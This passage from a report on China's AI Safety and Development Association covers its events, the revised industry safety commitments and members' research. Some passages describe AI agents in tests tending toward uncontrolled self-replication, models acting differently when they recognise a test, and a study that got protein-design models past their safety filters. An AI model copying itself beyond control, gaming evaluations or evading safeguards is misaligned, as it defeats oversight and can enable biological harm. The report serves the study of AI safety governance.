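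Fu adds a third concern, geopolitical interference, which takes up much of the article. She blames the United States for trying to block China's technological progress and says this has damaged the atmosphere for cooperation. In her account, American companies lead in cutting-edge research and China leads in applying AI, and the safest path would be to combine the two. She recalls telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries stayed at odds and turned advanced AI on each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". The Paris Initiative mentions geopolitical tension only in passing, without blaming anyone.

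Fu disagreed with Bengio, who was on the same panel, about open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, study and change. Most Chinese companies favour this approach, and Fu defended it. She writes that open models carry risks, but that people find their weaknesses sooner and developers can fix them promptly. She was more worried about large companies that keep their models secret. Bengio warned that criminals could misuse open models. According to the BBC, he conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's assistant than in OpenAI's ChatGPT, whose code is secret.

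Fu and Bengio were partly talking about different dangers. Fu's argument is strong for accidental flaws, which outsiders can find and the developer can correct in the next version. It doesn't address Bengio's worry about deliberate misuse, because a criminal who has downloaded a model can keep the old version and remove its safeguards. This is also a problem for the Paris Initiative, in which CnAISDA wants the world to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading, because a developer can't recall every copy of a model after publishing it. Neither Fu's article nor the Initiative deals with this conflict.

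Her defence was a little more cautious in Chinese. In *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), her centre's Chinese account of the panel, she describes the benefits of open source "at the present stage", a qualification missing from the English.

Chinese policymakers may yet use that qualification. Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in his July 2026 speech. But Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, noted speculation that Chinese companies would soon be unable to keep publishing their models, because training costs are rising and more powerful models are riskier to release. She expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Arcesati cited media reports of possible limits on access to Chinese open models, but wrote that it was unclear whether the motive was safety or fear of leaking Chinese technology.

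## What CnAISDA has announced and done since its launch

CnAISDA's known public record consists mainly of three events, one in Paris and two in Shanghai, and two documents: the Paris Initiative and a revised set of safety commitments for Chinese AI companies.

### The launch event in Paris

CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025 at a one-day conference that Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute organised on its behalf. The Tsinghua institute counted over 60 experts, more than 150 on-site registrations and more than 140,000 online viewers.

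Accounts differ on the event's title. The institute gives it as "Advancements in AI Technology and Its Applications", while Singer and colleagues call it "Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development". These are almost certainly the same event, because both accounts name the same two organisers. Singer and colleagues' title may have come from the Paris Initiative, which has a matching title and which CnAISDA shared at the event. The institute's title is more likely to be official because it comes from the organisers. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance in industry, also uses the institute's title, but for a CnAISDA side event at the World AI Conference in July 2025, which looks like a mistake.

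Several of the Chinese talks fitted the Tsinghua title well. Hu Guodong, who directs an industry ministry laboratory on AI applications, described uses in farming, industry, shopping and medicine. Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, outlined China's plans and standards for AI and mentioned a set of industry safety commitments. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, described five levels of progress toward machines that think like humans, from the basic training of language models to consciousness. He placed current systems between the second level, alignment and reasoning, and the third, in which a system teaches itself. Andrew Yao praised DeepSeek for making large models cheaper and said there was a sound basis for international cooperation on safety.

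The two foreign speakers whose talks the institute summarised were more specific about extreme risks. Max Tegmark argued that companies and governments were racing towards human-level AI without enough research on how to control it. He wanted powerful systems to pass safety evaluations before deployment, as medicines and nuclear facilities do. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, said that preventing a loss of control depends mostly on the few countries with the most advanced technology, while deepfakes and misinformation are mainly a matter for national laws. He saw limits to what the UN could do and thought a global network of safety institutes could be a foundation for wider governance. His argument supports the case for having CnAISDA, although the Paris Initiative gives the UN a more central role than he did.

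During questions, Yao suggested a standing dialogue between developing countries and those with advanced AI, with exchanges for students and scholars. In its account of the event, the institute didn't report any agreement on this or a date for another meeting. It also didn't mention the Paris Initiative, the event's lasting product.

### The 2025 plenary in Shanghai

According to Concordia AI, CnAISDA's next major public activity came five months later and was much more prominent. On the afternoon of 26 July 2025, it organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety at the World AI Conference. The conference has three leading sessions, a main forum and two plenaries, along with more than 100 smaller forums. The leading sessions in 2024 covered global governance, industrial development and scientific frontiers, so this was the first leading session to focus explicitly on safety.

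Although AI safety had become more prominent in the programme, the number of safety events barely changed. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance in 2025, up from 15 the year before.

Wu Wei, Shanghai's executive vice mayor, opened the session, and Huo Fupeng of the planning commission confirmed the government's support for CnAISDA. Huo also cited the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's "45-degree law" as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. Under this principle, safety should improve in proportion to a system's abilities, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. Turing Award winners Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and David Patterson attended.

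The public could follow the session online. CGTN, the state broadcaster, advertised it in *Live* (2025) as a public forum on how to balance innovation with oversight and share AI's benefits fairly. The panels also covered more technical subjects, including risks from large numbers of interacting AI agents and ways to verify that others are keeping to an agreement. AI Frontiers considers the discussion notable and thinks many in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time.

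Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT, called AI's rapid development a "double-edged sword" and warned that people could misuse advanced systems in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Foreign safety institutes had been testing for some of these dangers since 2023, but Concordia AI considers the warning significant because CAICT evaluates models, advises policymakers and helps to write standards.

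It is less clear how far the concern has spread. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, a US policy organisation, attended the conference a year later. He writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of essays by him, Triolo and colleagues, that people close to China's regulators still understood safety mainly as security and control of information, and paid comparatively little attention to weapons misuse. He doesn't name these people, but his account suggests that Yu's warning had not yet become a general priority.

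Other safety initiatives from the same week are easy to confuse with CnAISDA's work. Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed the "Shanghai Consensus" through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a separate series of meetings. In it, Chinese and foreign experts warned that future AI might deceive people and escape their control. The conference issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which included shared safety-testing platforms whose results different countries would recognise.

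### The revised safety commitments

The plenary also produced the "China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework". Yu released it with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai laboratory and CCID, according to ITHome's technology news report *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025).

The framework revised the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, which came out in December 2024, before CnAISDA's launch. CAICT, which runs the alliance's secretariat, drafted the commitments. Seventeen companies signed them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

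CAICT also led the revision, but its preamble presents the framework as an initiative of CnAISDA's members. The table summarises the promises.

| Commitment | What a company promises | Change in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk management | Appoint a safety lead and a specialist team; set risk baselines; manage risks from development through deployment | None |
| 2. Testing | Have testers attack a model before its release or update; check its reliability in fields such as medicine and finance | None |
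| 3. Data | Detect poisoned training data; protect business secrets and users' privacy | None |
| 4. Infrastructure | Monitor hardware and software; run penetration tests; prepare for incidents | None |
| 5. Transparency | Disclose safety practices and a model's abilities, limits and risks | None |
| 6. Frontier safety | Do safety research and publish the findings; prevent risks in frontier fields, including abuse in high-risk settings | Adds prevention of frontier risks and abuse; drops references to agents and embodied AI |
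| 7. International cooperation | Join global dialogues; share experience of managing risks; teach the public about AI | New |

The original sixth commitment was to advance frontier safety research. The new version also requires companies to prevent safety and security risks in "frontier fields", and to assess and prevent abuse of AI in high-risk settings. But it does not define "frontier" or "high-risk", and it no longer refers to agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) or embodied AI (systems that control machines such as robots). The framework also does not mention weapons of mass destruction, which Yu had named in the same session, or a model escaping its operators' control, although the general promise to prevent frontier risks could cover the latter.

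The seventh commitment extends CnAISDA's international role to companies, which promise to take part in "global dialogues on AI safety, security and governance" and to share good practice in identifying, assessing and reducing risks. The rest of the commitment covers social responsibility, including training people to use AI and narrowing the gap in access to it. A company could meet the whole commitment without giving a foreign institute access to a model or any test results.

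AI Frontiers describes the original Chinese commitments as closely mirroring those that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Both emphasize testing and disclosure, but they differ on when a company must act. The Seoul signatories pledged to set concrete risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures, while the Chinese framework lets each company choose "realistic" risk baselines and doesn't specify what happens if a model exceeds them.

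Some Chinese developers have also accepted the Seoul terms. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw the Paris summit as a chance for American and Chinese companies to agree on safety measures. Two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined Zhipu AI on the list of Seoul signatories at that point. Geopolitechs reports that the organisers added their names to a website two days before the summit, without an announcement. As of October 2025, according to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and compliance among other signatories was patchy.

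#### Who signed the revised version

Concordia AI found five new names on the commitments' website in July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. It describes them as joining the original 17. AI Frontiers, by contrast, reports that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from the second round.

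CAICT's January 2026 report largely explains the difference. According to the report, 22 companies had signed the December 2024 commitments, which matches the original 17 plus the five newcomers. The report mentions the July 2025 framework separately, without any signatories. The newcomers therefore seem to have signed the 2024 commitments, and DeepSeek, as one of the original 17, should still be among the 22. The revised framework may never have had a list of company signatories.

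If so, AI Frontiers is right that DeepSeek did not sign the new text, but that is weak evidence that DeepSeek had turned away from its earlier promises. It also means the new language on frontier risks and international dialogue may not bind any company, even as a voluntary pledge.

The companies' reporting also follows the older version of the commitments. CAICT writes that 18 companies disclosed their practices in July 2025 and lists six subjects, one for each original commitment. The website summarises 43 common practices, but Concordia AI found them fairly generic and of little help in judging a particular company.

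CAICT promised to follow the framework with more disclosure, testing and verification. Its report describes safety tests by the industry alliance that cover content, data security and ethics. These matter to a company that must comply with Chinese regulations, but they are very different from the weapons risks that Yu raised. Graylin likewise found that Chinese frontier developers generally treated safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own.

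### The closed-door dialogue of July 2026

There is little record of CnAISDA activity in the year after the plenary. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from autumn 2025, covers a revised cybersecurity law, a new standard for AI emergencies and a range of technical papers, but no CnAISDA activity. This is weak evidence of inactivity, since a newsletter can easily miss a private meeting, and this issue came out before the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

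CnAISDA's latest known event took place on 18 July 2026, again during the World AI Conference. This time it was a closed-door evening workshop, "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure: Evaluation, Standards and Cooperation", with more than 70 participants. CnAISDA hosted it with three Tsinghua centres and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies. One of the co-hosts, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, published the only detailed account.

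Yao opened with three categories of risk: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". The account doesn't define them. Long-horizon loss of control presumably refers to systems that gradually slip out of human supervision while working on a long task. Cognitive erosion probably means that people think and judge less well as they come to rely on AI. The Paris Initiative uses neither term, although it covers misuse and threats to human survival.

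Three talks followed. Xue Lan spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, and Xu Wei of Tsinghua about safety benchmarks, standard sets of tests for comparing models. Xu Jia, a researcher at the Shanghai laboratory, presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model". A maturity model usually grades an organisation on how established its procedures are, from improvised responses to routine, measured processes. Such a grade would complement a benchmark, because a company whose current model scores well can still be badly prepared for the next one. The institute doesn't explain what levels Xu Jia's maturity model has or who would award them.

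Participants discussed evaluation methods, the role of safety institutes, and how countries might recognise each other's standards. Mutual recognition would let a developer rely on one country's safety tests in another, which only works if both countries trust the methods. The conference's action plan had called for something similar a year earlier, but the workshop doesn't appear to have produced an agreement on it. The account also doesn't mention any talk on power grids, hospitals or other critical infrastructure, despite the title.

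Yao told the participants that AI safety needs open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. The published account of the workshop falls short of that, because it gives no results, doesn't name the Tsinghua benchmarks and doesn't mention a joint statement. Participants may have learned more at the workshop itself, which may have been private to make it easier for officials and researchers to speak frankly.

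The following month, Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua who had reviewed the institute's account, made a more concrete proposal. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong argues that rivals should not wait for political trust before cooperating. Independent testers would examine a model's most dangerous abilities before release. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model had run and what it had done, and cryptographic methods would let an outsider check the records without seeing the model's internal data. Dong concedes that the tools are at an early stage and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The article gives Dong's own view and doesn't mention CnAISDA.

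### What members do under their own names

The Shanghai laboratory's work is the easiest to mistake for CnAISDA's. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers on identifying, measuring and reducing severe risks. It includes red lines and early warning indicators for seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. An accompanying technical report describes tests of 18 Chinese and foreign models against these red lines and indicators.

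The framework sets the kind of thresholds that CnAISDA had called for in Paris. But the laboratory and Concordia AI wrote it, and the laboratory presented its safety work at the conference's other plenary, which it had co-organised. AI Frontiers describes the framework and tests as a significant step for China, but considers the field far less developed there than in the United States and Britain.

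The laboratory then studied self-replication in more detail. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, the laboratory's researchers put AI agents in two situations where copying themselves might seem useful, a sudden surge in workload and a cut in the resources they needed to operate. The researchers tracked four steps: noticing the problem, forming an intention to self-replicate, making a copy, and checking that the copy had served its purpose. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

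In another of the Asia Society essays, Paul Triolo describes CnAISDA as part of a wider network of specialised organisations. He says the Shanghai laboratory builds tools for testing models, while groups in Beijing work more on which risks matter and how to govern them. He associates safety maturity models with Tsinghua, but a Shanghai researcher presented one at CnAISDA's workshop, so the division may be less clear than he suggests. Triolo also notes that the Shanghai laboratory develops frontier models itself and that there is little public evidence it can demand access to other companies' models before release.

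None of these accounts mentions a joint test, shared dataset or research report under CnAISDA's own name. In February 2025, DigiChina described China's role in the safety institutes' joint testing exercises as uncertain, and no later account reports CnAISDA joining one.

Individual members work with foreign researchers. In 2025, Peking University and two other Chinese universities collaborated with Stanford and Princeton on SafeProtein, a test of AI models that design proteins. The researchers collected 429 toxic and viral proteins and tried to get the models to reproduce them despite the models' safety filters. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, they succeeded in up to 70% of attempts.
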